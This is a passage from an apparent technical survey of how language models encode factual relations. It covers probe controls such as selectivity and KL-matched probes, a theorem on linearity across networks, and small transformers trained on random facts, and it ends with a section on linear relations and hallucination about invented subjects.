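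Names and genders are the weakest example. Their faithfulness of 53% is about what guessing between two answers would give, and it was measured on fewer than ten test names. The prediction error also depends on how one scores the lens. The figure of +29 points counts only the exact token that the model gave. In the main analysis, Rohweder and colleagues accepted any word for the right gender, which gave a median rank of about 11th. Other relations with similar ranks, such as countries and their languages or athletes and their sports, have a faithfulness of 95% or more. With this scoring, the gender map therefore does much worse than predicted, rather than better.

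The presidents' years are a more convincing case, although the researchers left them out of this comparison. The lens ranked the birth year only about 28,000th, yet the map's output matched the model's 74% of the time. Almost every president has a different birth year, but the score depends only on the first three digits, so the map only has to identify the decade, out of about two dozen.

Faithfulness is only 7% for fathers. The fact that each answer belongs to only one subject can't be the whole explanation, because that is also true of capitals. But fathers have far more plausible names, and the model rarely mentions a person's father unprompted. Based on this low salience alone, faithfulness would be about 45%, so the number of plausible names probably explains part of the gap. However, that estimate comes from a line fitted to fewer than 30 relations, and the relations with the most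 possible answers also tend to have the least salient answers.

The number of answers may also reflect how generic a relation is. Popovič and Färber's relation probes also did worse on relations with many objects, and crowding among the answers would not directly explain this, since those probes never have to select an answer. The researchers suggest that such relations may be more generic and therefore harder for the model to recognise.

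Testing the father map with only 24 candidate names, including the right one, could separate these possibilities. If it then did nearly as well as the capital map, the number of competing names would be the main reason it does poorly. If it still failed, the subject's hidden state probably does not contain the father's name in a form that a linear map can extract. None of these studies reports such a test.

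## What a trained probe can and cannot show

Lu and colleagues' regressions and Christ and colleagues' tensor network learned their maps from pairs of subjects and objects. Hernandez and colleagues avoided such training because a probe can learn to solve the task itself, in which case its score overstates what the language model encodes. But training takes little compute, and with enough examples it can find linear structure that derivatives miss. To judge a trained probe's score, we need to know how well the probe could score if the hidden states contained nothing relevant.

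### Memorising instead of reading

An affine map on GPT-J's hidden states can fit any labels for up to 4,097 subjects in general position, and the relations in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues have only 19 to 994 examples each. The largest relation pairs 994 people with their mothers, and a map could fit it even if the mothers were assigned at random. A probe should therefore be judged only by its scores on examples it was not trained on.

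Those scores also have to beat the majority baseline. For landmarks and their continents, where 74% of the answers are Antarctica, a probe could reach 75% accuracy while learning almost nothing about individual landmarks.

The choice of test examples also matters, because a probe can memorise a subject's label in training and reuse it if the same subject appears in the test set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes rely on such memorisation. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences and tested them on new ones, but most words in the new sentences had also occurred in training.

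For comparison, a control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might be tagged as a verb and "run" as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
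|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that the hidden states encode grammar, because it could have memorised most of those tags. The linear probe's accuracy is stronger evidence, though that probe also memorised a lot.

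Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse a conclusion about where a model encodes something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

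*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. It also points out that the task can be solved as well as possible without learning anything, by looking up the tag of each word seen in training and giving the most common tag to all others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. When its experiments replaced the language model with a randomly initialised one, accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially, so memorising also depends on how easily the probe can tell words apart in the hidden states. Selectivity nevertheless remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents it as the baseline for reading a probe's accuracy.

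A simpler safeguard for factual relations is to ensure that no subject appears in both the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task can't exceed the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. If every test subject is new, the best strategy for random labels is to always predict the most common one, so the control task adds nothing to the majority baseline. Most relation datasets list each subject once per relation, so an ordinary split into training and test examples is enough. A dataset with many sentences about the same athletes would need either a split by athlete or a control task that assigns each athlete a random sport.

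### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect something that plays no part in the model's answers. Belinkov (2021) considers this a main limitation of the method in *Probing Classifiers*. The probe is trained separately from the language model, and its training does not depend on what the later layers do with the hidden state.

Belinkov reviews an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues that shows how such unused information can arise. They trained models on data in which some property of the text had the same value in every example, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' hidden states.

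Elazar and colleagues tested use directly by deleting information. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed its direction from the hidden states. For a direction w of length one, this means replacing s with

s − (w · s)w,

which makes the dot product with w zero. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so they trained a new probe and removed its direction too, and continued in this way. They then checked how much worse the language model had become at predicting words. Properties that probes could read very accurately did not always cause a large drop when removed.

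In an earlier experiment with a more encouraging result, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's hidden states using a probe for whether a verb's subject is singular or plural. The model became better at choosing between forms like "is" and "are". So probes sometimes find features that the model uses, but an intervention is needed to show that it uses them. Hernandez and colleagues made this kind of intervention with their edits, but they did not run the deletion test.

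### Matching the model's probabilities

Valer and colleagues trained their probe to reproduce the language model's own answers, including its degree of confidence in each. They start with a context, such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie", and a query with a short list of possible answers, such as whether the sentence is in the past, present or future tense. Given both the context and the query, the model assigns a probability to each listed answer, which they rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The relation is linear at a given layer if one can calculate the same probabilities from the hidden state s that the model produces for the context alone:

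p(y | context, query) = exp(w_y · s + b_y) / Σ exp(w_z · s + b_z).

Each possible answer y has a vector w_y and a constant b_y, and the sum runs over the listed answers z. The equation must hold for every context. Valer and colleagues also define a weaker version that requires only the same top answer. This is close to faithfulness, except that the choice is among the listed answers rather than the whole vocabulary.

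In practice no probe matches exactly, so they train it to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities q are from the model's probabilities p:

D = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)).

The divergence is zero only when the probe and the model give the same probabilities. Suppose the model gives past, present and future the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A probe that gives 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 has a divergence of about 0.04, and one that gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has a divergence of about 0.55. Both probes have the same top answer as the model, so the weaker version, which compares only top answers, scores them equally.

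They used four datasets with 8,000 to 10,000 sentences each, training on 80% of the sentences and testing on the rest. The queries are about a sentence's language (out of 20), its tense, whether it is true, and whether it states a fact or an opinion.

Two checks guard against empty results. For the first, they shuffle the hidden states, so that each set of answer probabilities belongs to some other sentence's state, and train the same probe again. Any success on test sentences must then come from the overall distribution of answers. The second detects a model that gives nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, which a probe can match with constants alone. It uses entropy, written H, which is 0 when one answer is certain and log k when all k answers are equally likely. The collapse score is

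c = 1 − (H(average of p) − average of H(p)) / log k.

If the model gives "yes" probability 1 for half the sentences and "no" probability 1 for the other half, the average distribution is an even split with entropy log 2, while the distribution for each sentence has entropy 0, so c = 0. If the model gives "yes" probability 0.9 for every sentence, the average distribution has the same entropy as the distribution for each sentence, so c = 1.

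The collapse score c also gives the divergence of the best probe that ignores the hidden state, a baseline that Valer and colleagues do not report. This probe always outputs the average of the model's probabilities, so its divergence is H(average of p) − average of H(p), which equals (1 − c) log k. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published collapse scores, so its values are approximate. The other columns show results from each model's middle layer.

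| Model and query | Model's F1 against the truth | Probe's F1 against the model | Probe's divergence | Best constant's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 1.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tense | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, subjectivity | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 0.59 | 0.62 | 2.19 | 2.34 |
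| Gemma-2-2B, tense | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B, truth | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

In Llama, the probe's divergence was less than a tenth of the constant's for language, tense and truth, and about a quarter for subjectivity. The shuffled probe did worse than the constant, with divergences from 0.49 to 2.04. These four properties are therefore close to linear in Llama, even by the strict standard.

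Gemma's results are much weaker than its F1 scores suggest. For truth, the probe usually picks the same answer as the model, but its probabilities are only slightly better than the constant's. One likely reason is that the probe imitates Gemma's tendency to give very high probabilities, so each mistake produces a large divergence. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the probe gives it 0.01, the divergence for that sentence is about 4.5. Errors like this on a tenth of the sentences would add 0.45 to the average, which is about the size of the whole divergence. For language, the probe is barely better than a constant and often picks a different answer from the model's.

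The table omits subjectivity in Gemma because the model gave nearly the same probabilities for all sentences, with a collapse score of 0.91. The probe's F1 against the model was 0.50, no better than with shuffled states.

Valer and colleagues trained their probe on Llama's probabilities and, for comparison, trained an SVM to predict only Llama's top answer. The SVM agreed with Llama nearly as often as the probe did, with F1 scores from 0.85 to 0.98, but its divergences were much larger, ranging from 0.17 to 0.79. Most studies of relation maps count only top answers, so even their best scores don't show that a map reproduces the model's probabilities.

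The wording of the query mattered little in Llama. Its F1 for truth stayed at 0.93 or 0.94 whether the answers were "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", or "Yes" and "No". The largest change came from asking in Italian what language a sentence was in, which lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.90. In Gemma, the choice of labels for truth mattered considerably in the early layers but little in the middle ones.

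### Where the Jacobian method missed structure

Valer and colleagues also computed maps from derivatives, as Hernandez and colleagues did. These maps came close to the trained probe's performance only for truth, doing slightly worse in Llama and slightly better in Gemma. For the other properties, the derivatives gave no usable linear approximation, even where the trained probe worked well, as it did for tense in both models. In two cases, the maps seemed to predict the model's answers mostly because they reproduced a bias in those answers. With the prompt used for this method, Llama tended to answer "False" to the subjectivity query, and Gemma tended to answer "Arabic" or "Swahili" when asked about the language.

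The comparison has some problems. The trained probe learned from thousands of sentences, whereas each Jacobian map used five. The two methods also used different prompts, which changed the model's answers. For three of Llama's four properties, the best value of β was 5, the highest tried, so a larger value might have improved the maps.

Still, the result shows that a failed Jacobian map doesn't prove a relation is nonlinear. The Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes near a few examples, but a trained probe can find a linear pattern across the whole dataset even if the function is curved near each point. This weakens the inference that GPT-J finds company CEOs nonlinearly. The other linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried on that relation also used only eight examples.

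The new probe is poorly suited to CEOs, however, because it learns a separate vector for each possible answer and so needs many examples of each. Nearly every company in the dataset has a different CEO, so the probe would usually have learned almost nothing about the name of a new company's CEO. A map whose output goes through the unembedding doesn't need examples of every answer. The capital map, for example, outputs capitals that never occurred in its examples.

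The four properties also belong to sentences rather than to people or places. A sentence's language is visible in its words, and its tense is often visible in a single verb. The model doesn't need to recall either from training, the way it must recall that Miles Davis played the trumpet. Only truth depends on stored facts. Rejecting the statement that the capital of Laos is Vienna requires some stored information about Laos, though the answer is still one of two words.

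The split between training and test data may also be too lenient for the truth probe. Valer and colleagues divided the data by sentence, so sentences about the same country could appear in both sets. Shuffling the answers would not reveal whether the probe had memorised something about each country, because shuffling also removes any pattern it could have memorised.

### The all-or-none theorem

Two networks with identical next-token probabilities can have different hidden states, so a relation might be linear in only one of them. Marconato and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a relation that is linear in one such network is also linear in the other.

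The argument is short when the vectors fill the whole space. Write h(x) for the final hidden state after the text x, and u_y for the unembedding vector of token y minus that of some fixed reference token. The probabilities determine every difference between scores, so a second network with the same probabilities, with vectors u′ and h′, satisfies

u_y · h(x) = u′_y · h′(x)

for every token y and text x. Suppose both networks use d dimensions, and choose d tokens whose vectors u_y are linearly independent. Make these the rows of a matrix U, and the second network's vectors for the same tokens the rows of U′. Then Uh = U′h′, and therefore

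h = U⁻¹U′h′ = Mh′,

with the same matrix M for every text. If the hidden states h also fill all d dimensions, M has an inverse. The two networks' final hidden states then differ only by a change of coordinates.

Now suppose the relation is affine in the first network:

h(subject and relation) = A h(subject) + a.

Substituting Mh′ for h and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

h′(subject and relation) = M⁻¹AM h′(subject) + M⁻¹a.

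The relation is affine in the second network too, although with a different matrix and constant.

The full theorem also covers networks whose vectors do not fill the space, and networks with different numbers of dimensions. In these cases it needs an extra condition, because hidden states can contain parts that have no effect on the next token. Suppose that only the first coordinate affects the probabilities. One network has the final state (x, z) after the subject alone, and its first coordinate is z after the subject and the relation. The relation is linear, because it moves the second coordinate into first place. Another network could have the state (x, z³) after the subject and still have z as its first coordinate after the relation. Both networks give the same probabilities for every text, but the relation is not linear in the second one.

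The condition excludes such cases by requiring that the part of the subject's state that the map uses and the part of the output that it predicts both lie in the subspaces that affect next-token probabilities. This holds if the vectors span the space, which is plausible for a model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions.

When the condition holds, the theorem implies that if a relation is linear in one network but not in another, the two networks must give different next-token probabilities for some text. Linearity is therefore not a quirk of one network's internal coordinates, and retraining a network cannot remove it without changing the network's outputs for some text.

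The theorem does not explain why linearity arises, and it applies only to networks whose probabilities are exactly equal. Real networks trained on the same text do not end up with identical probabilities. Marconato and colleagues argue that even perfect training might not make them identical, because a fixed number of dimensions limits which distributions a network can represent, and because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, although some sequences never occur in real text. The theorem does not show that two networks with nearly equal probabilities have nearly equal linearity. It also requires the networks to share a vocabulary, so it does not apply to a comparison of Llama with Gemma.

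The theorem also does not apply directly to the probe results. It concerns final hidden states, but the results come from the middle layers, and the probe's divergence often got worse in the last layers. In the theorem, the query comes after the sentence, but Valer and colleagues put it before the sentence because this makes the model's answers better defined.

Some regularities are more common than the theorem predicts. Plots of whole vectors often show parallel offsets between related words, although networks that output the same probabilities need to share these offsets only within the subspace that affects the output. Large distortions outside that subspace would disrupt the parallel pattern without changing any prediction, so Marconato and colleagues infer that such distortions must be small in practice. They suggest that the vectors may fill the whole space, or that the architecture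 or training procedure favours networks without large distortions.

### What counts as the right answer

Even with a sound probing method, the results depend on how researchers score the answers. Faithfulness and causality scores are based only on the first token of the object, and Rohweder and colleagues found that this token often does not identify the object. In the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, the names of 29 of the 69 universities begin with "University", so a map can score well on that relation even if its outputs don't distinguish between these universities.

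Rohweder and colleagues calculated the percentage of each relation's distinct objects that share their first token with another object. It was 61% for people's mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities, and it exceeded 25% for 6 of the 47 relations. Because only the first token is scored, two mothers called Mary count as the same answer. The maps for parents do very badly even with this lenient scoring, so scoring full names could only lower their results.

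First-token scoring can also reject correct answers. In the test on capitals and largest cities, the model wrote "Sao Paulo" without the accent, which starts with a different token from "São Paulo". "Delhi" counted as wrong because the dataset has "New Delhi". Conversely, the first token of Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau, is "N", so a map that produced only this letter received credit for the whole name. These errors roughly cancelled out for the unmodified maps in that test, but each error changes a score by about 5 percentage points because the test has only 22 countries.

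Scoring also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so a fact that is a reasonable test for one model can be meaningless for another. Hernandez and colleagues left out the two relations about presidents' years for LLaMA-13B because its tokenizer splits years into single digits.

The model may also take a name to mean someone or something else. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token from the entity lens was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word. Rohweder and colleagues trace this to a law firm called Thommessen that is known for work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" produced "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised control of machine tools. In each case, the last part of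 the name seems to have influenced the result more than the rest.

Such mix-ups can make a relation look less linear than it is. The model might infer from the other examples in the prompt that Sobel is an actor, while the hidden state for the name mostly describes the rabbi. A map applied to this state would then give the wrong occupation even if the relation between people and their occupations were perfectly linear. Hernandez and colleagues partly avoided the problem by keeping only facts that the model gets right, since confusing two people usually leads to a wrong answer. Rohweder and colleagues kept all facts, so mix-ups are more likely to affect their scores. But they describe only a few examples and don't report how many subjects are affected. They also identified the mix-ups from the output of the entity lens, which could itself be misleading.

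They recommend that future datasets score complete objects and check which person or thing a model associates with each name. Checking these associations takes careful testing, but scoring complete objects is difficult for any linear map of this kind. The map predicts the hidden state from which the model produces its next token, and that state may not contain the rest of the name. So far, the experiments on mothers have measured only how well a linear map predicts the first token of the mother's name.

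## Small transformers trained on random facts

Real facts complicate experiments because a model can partly guess them, as when a surname suggests a nationality. A large model also has too many parts for anyone to test a proposed mechanism completely. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by training small transformers on randomly generated facts.

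Their data has N subjects and R relations. For each relation, they used a shuffled list of the subjects as the answers, so relation 5 might take subject 17 to number 3,042. Each subject and each relation is a single token, and the model has to produce the answer from those two tokens. All relations share the same N possible answers, but knowing one answer is practically no help with any other, so the model has to memorise all N × R facts.

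### Two ways to store a fact

The first possibility is a lookup table in the network's weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed this mathematically. Every token has a fixed random vector of length one. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the subjects' vectors and u₁, u₂ and so on are those of their answers, the simplest memory is the matrix

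W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying it by the first subject's vector gives

We₁ = u₁ + (e₂ · e₁)u₂ + (e₃ · e₁)u₃ + …

Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so their dot products are small and u₁ stands out. The subject's vector here identifies the subject but contains no information about its attributes.

Nichani and colleagues proved that a d × d matrix can store roughly d² subject-answer pairs, up to logarithmic factors, if every subject has a different answer. When facts also include a relation, attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's, and the feed-forward part stores an answer for each sum. The number of weights must then grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Their proof assumes that no two relations share an answer, which is true of capitals and presidents, for example.

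*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) contrasts this kind of memory with a geometric one, in which the learned vectors reflect how things are related. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out a possible form of geometric memory for facts. Each subject's vector is a superposition, or sum, of vectors for its attributes, and a small network selects the attribute that matches the relation.

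A toy version needs only two relations, instrument and birthplace. Give each answer a code of two numbers, each 1 or −1: trumpet is (1, −1), guitar is (1, 1), Alton is (−1, 1) and Seattle is (−1, −1). The instrument's code goes into the first two coordinates of the subject's vector and the birthplace's into the last two. Miles Davis was born in Alton, Illinois, so his vector is

(1, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, −1, 1) = (1, −1, −1, 1).

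The relation adds a fifth number j, which is 1 for the instrument and 2 for the birthplace. The network now has to keep one pair of coordinates and delete the other. It can do this with the function [x]₊, which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each coordinate v becomes

[v − t]₊ − [−v − t]₊,

with t = 2|j − 1| for the first pair and t = 2|j − 2| for the second. When t = 0, the formula returns v unchanged. When t = 2, it returns 0, because v − 2 and −v − 2 are both negative.

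For a prompt about the instrument, the first pair has t = 0 and stays (1, −1), while the second has t = 2 and becomes (0, 0). The pairs sum to (1, −1), which represents the trumpet. For a prompt about the birthplace, the sum is (−1, 1), which represents Alton.

This network contains no facts about musicians. Given the vector for Jimi Hendrix, (1, 1, −1, −1), the same weights return the guitar or Seattle, depending on the relation. The network is nonlinear, but it needs the nonlinearity only to switch between relations. For the instrument relation alone, the output is always the first two coordinates of the subject's vector, which is a linear map o = Ws. A Jacobian computed from Miles Davis would therefore be exactly right for Hendrix, with no correcting factor. If real models worked like this, it would explain why one matrix per relation can be enough.

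Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version that uses attention to select. It has one head per relation, which attends to the subject only when the prompt contains that relation and then copies the matching part of the vector. This version is closer to what Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where attention heads extract the answer.

### Why the dimension grows with a logarithm

The theorem of Ravfogel and colleagues says that a one-layer transformer can answer all N × R questions correctly with vectors whose length d is proportional to R log N. Their proof uses

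d = 6R log₂ N + 1,

although the statement of the theorem has a 4 in place of the 6. The selecting network needs a number of neurons on the order of R log N.

The logarithm appears because the vector only has to identify the answers. A code of k numbers, each 1 or −1, has 2ᵏ possible values, so 12 numbers can distinguish 4,096 answers and 13 can distinguish 8,192. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a fixed number of coordinates per relation. The factor R appears because the answers to different relations are independent, so each relation needs its own part of the vector.

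The factor of 6 makes the codes long enough to differ from one another in many places. The model scores each candidate by the dot product of the candidate's code with the output. If two 12-number codes differ in only one place, the right one scores 12 and the wrong one scores 10. With 72 numbers per code, one can choose 4,096 codes so that the right answer scores 72 and no other scores above 54. The last coordinate holds the relation's number.

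The facts are now stored in the table of subject vectors instead of the layers' weights, but they are not compressed. The table has N rows of length d, so its size grows in proportion to N × R × log N, as does the space needed to write down N × R random answers.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) measured this shift in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* by training one-layer transformers on random facts with three relations and searching for the smallest d that allowed perfect recall. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the fitted d rose only from about 3 to about 20. A statistical test accepted a logarithmic curve and rejected a power law, but it could distinguish them only with data sets of more than 6,240 facts. The embedding table grew from 25% to 99% of all parameters. The models with at least 1,560 facts stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter,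 counting those in the table.

In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied how many belonged to each subject. With one relation, d = 6 was enough. With 64 relations and only 144 subjects, the model needed d ≈ 46, and the table then held about 9,600 numbers. At 2 bits each, those numbers could store less than a third of the 66,000 bits that the facts require, so most of the facts must have been in the other weights. This suggests that the superposition account suits data with many subjects and few relations, which is also the case Ravfogel and colleagues had in mind.

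### What the trained networks learned

The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training finds it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations, using vectors of 32 to 768 numbers. As a control, they repeated the experiments with the subjects' vectors frozen at their random starting values. A frozen vector can't encode any attributes, so these networks had to store the facts in their other weights.

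With learned vectors, 128 numbers were enough for perfect recall at every number of relations tried, far fewer than the 1,153 that the proof requires for 16 relations. With frozen vectors, perfect recall with 16 relations took 512 numbers.

The researchers also varied the number of subjects, N, from 128 to 32,768, with 8 relations, and looked for the smallest d that gave 95% accuracy. With learned vectors, this minimum d grew with the logarithm of N. With frozen vectors, it grew roughly in proportion to N when the feed-forward width was fixed, and to the square root of N when the width grew with d. The frozen-vector results are what one would expect from a lookup table, since the number of feed-forward weights is proportional to d in the first case and to d² in the second.

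Three further tests looked at how the networks stored the facts.

For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from subject vectors to answer vectors and tested it on subjects left out of the fit. In networks with enough capacity, the maps found almost every answer for every relation. With frozen vectors, they did no better than chance. The usual worries about trained probes hardly apply here, because the facts are random and no answer is more common than another. The result also shows that a linear map can work even with many candidate answers. There were 4,096 candidates here, over four times as many as in the father relation, where the maps in GPT-J almost always fail.

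The researchers inverted these maps to change one answer, much as Hernandez and colleagues did, but they also checked the subject's other answers. Their score was the geometric mean of the share of edits that produced the new answer and the share of other answers that stayed the same. If 90% of edits worked but only 40% of the other answers stayed the same, the score would be 0.6. Scores were high in all networks with enough capacity, so an edit could change one relation without changing the others. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best of several ranks for the inverse in each network.

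The researchers then froze the trained network and drew new random answers for every subject and relation. For each subject, they calculated a vector from which the existing linear maps would give the new answers. With these vectors, the network reached what the researchers call "substantial accuracy" on the new facts. If its weights had stored the old facts, it would have scored near chance, as the networks from the frozen-vector control did. So the feed-forward part had learned to select an attribute from whatever the subject's vector contained.

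*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reports the opposite exchange, replacing the feed-forward part with one built to store different facts. This changes the intended facts almost perfectly and leaves the others unchanged. A transformer can evidently store its facts in either place, and the experiments with random facts do not determine which one a large language model uses.

### Errors when the vectors are too short

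If the vectors are too short to give each relation its own coordinates, attributes have to share coordinates, and the selecting network can no longer completely delete the unwanted attributes. The output should then be a mixture of the subject's attributes. This predicts errors in which the model gives the right subject's answer to the wrong relation, such as "Alton", Miles Davis's birthplace, when asked for his instrument.

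Ravfogel and colleagues classified every error made by networks trained on facts about 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. A randomly chosen wrong answer would be of this kind only 0.37% of the time.

| Subject vectors | Length d | Accuracy | Errors that answer the wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
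| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

The probabilities also look like mixtures. At d = 48, the network gave 36% of the probability to the right answer and 34% to the 15 other answers for the same subject. When it was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third.

The comparison at equal accuracy matters more than the comparison with chance, because a lookup table also produces some of these errors. Two questions about the same subject share half their input, so when given one, the table partly retrieves the answer to the other. That would explain why even the frozen networks made this error much more often than chance.

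When a language model confuses one capital with another, it gives the right kind of answer for the wrong subject. Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to their networks' error, but that error is the reverse, in which the network answers a different relation about the right subject. Answers belonging to similar subjects made up only about 3% of the networks' errors.

The lookup-table model of Nichani and colleagues is a closer match. Early in training, it has learned which answers belong to each relation but does not yet use the subject, so when prompted for a country's capital, it outputs the capital of a random country. This can't happen with the data of Ravfogel and colleagues, where every relation has the same possible answers, so the relation alone doesn't narrow them down.

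### From random facts to pretrained models

A pretrained model's embedding table has no entry for Miles Davis, only entries for "Miles" and "Davis". If the model represents him as a sum of attributes, its layers have to build that sum from facts stored in their weights. Both accounts could then be true of the same model. The early layers would act as a lookup table during enrichment, and later layers would select from the attributes the early layers had added.

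How names are tokenized affects how well linear maps recover facts. In an intermediate experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 sentences covering 42 relations of real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, until it recalled 99.4% of the answers. Linear maps from the names' starting vectors gave the right answer for 71% of new subjects. In a similar model with a single token for each name, they did so for over 97%.

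They then tested five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used the same 42 relations, which they had compiled with the language model Claude. For each relation and layer, they trained an affine map from the subject's hidden state to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token, and tested it on new subjects. Results were similar whether they took the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name or averaged it over all the name's tokens.

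They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank. An answer scores 1 if it ranks first in the whole vocabulary, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the measure is the average of these scores. The table shows the published results averaged over the five models.

| Subjects | Score from starting vectors | Score from best layer | Answer ranked first, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
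| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

Scores rose through the middle layers, as expected under enrichment. But the starting vectors already scored well, probably in part because many of the relations are easy to guess, such as a person's gender, religion or century of birth.

A replication on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to facts in Wikidata, gives a clearer comparison. For three of the models, Ravfogel and colleagues kept only facts whose answer was among the model's top three predictions. The maps ranked the right answer first 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for a majority baseline. Accuracy was about 85% for the languages a person speaks and about 55% for citizenship.

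These maps have a different target from those of Hernandez and colleagues, which approximate the model's last hidden state. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their maps on hundreds of true answers for most relations, and fit them directly to the answer's unembedding vector.

They describe their target as strictly more demanding and write that Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear encoding of it. But Hernandez and colleagues never tested a linear map onto unembedding vectors, which they used only as a comparison for their edits. The new target is also less demanding than it sounds, because both methods ultimately check only which token's unembedding vector best fits the map's output.

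The results for pretrained models are compatible with superposition but don't establish it. Some prompts mention the relation before the name, as in "The century in which" followed by the person's name. The hidden state at the name could then contain an answer prepared for that one question, rather than the answers to all questions. The evidence is also correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, because they edited vectors only in the small networks. Repeating their editing test in a large model would show whether one can change a person's birthplace without also changing their occupation or language.

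## What a relation's linearity predicts about a model's answers

An affine map gives an output for any vector, including a model's hidden state for a person who doesn't exist. Lu and colleagues suspect that this explains some hallucinations.

The hypothesis is that a model often answers questions about unfamiliar subjects when the relation is linear, because linearity makes it easy to produce a plausible object. Without this shortcut, the model would be more likely to decline to answer.

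Suppose someone asks a model which country the Varnholt Tower is in and who runs Quorvex Systems, neither of which exists. The tower's hidden state reflects its German-sounding name, and the map from landmarks to countries could turn that state into a vector close to "Germany". There is no comparable map for CEOs, because the maps from companies to CEOs almost never match the model's answer, even for real companies. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the model will make up an answer about the country but refuse to name a CEO.

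The second part requires the further assumption that whatever the model uses in place of the linear map fails in a way that later layers can detect, as a lookup might when nothing matches the name. Nonlinearity alone would not stop a model from inventing a CEO, because a nonlinear function also gives an output for every input.

### Questions about invented subjects

To test the hypothesis, Lu and colleagues built SyntHal, a dataset covering 15 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, with 200 invented subjects for each. They assembled the names from lists of parts, such as first and last names for people, and searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for matches. Only 5 of the 3,000 questions might refer to something that exists, and all 5 are about superheroes.

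The researchers asked four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer each question in a single short phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each response as a refusal or a hallucination. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination, even a hedged one. The researchers also labelled 200 responses themselves, and their labels all matched Gemini's.

Two of their published examples seem to fit the predicted contrast. A larger Mistral model, asked for the profession of Busu Bobaka, an invented person, answered that he is a YouTuber. Gemma, asked who Emily Brown's father is, replied that it had no information about him. But these responses come from different models and are only meant to illustrate the labels.

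The linearity scores come from real subjects. For each relation, Lu and colleagues fitted an affine map with the same ridge regression and data split as in their faithfulness test. This map goes from the subject's state in a middle layer to the object's state in the next-to-last layer, each averaged over the tokens of the name. On the held-out pairs, they calculated

Δcos = average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)],

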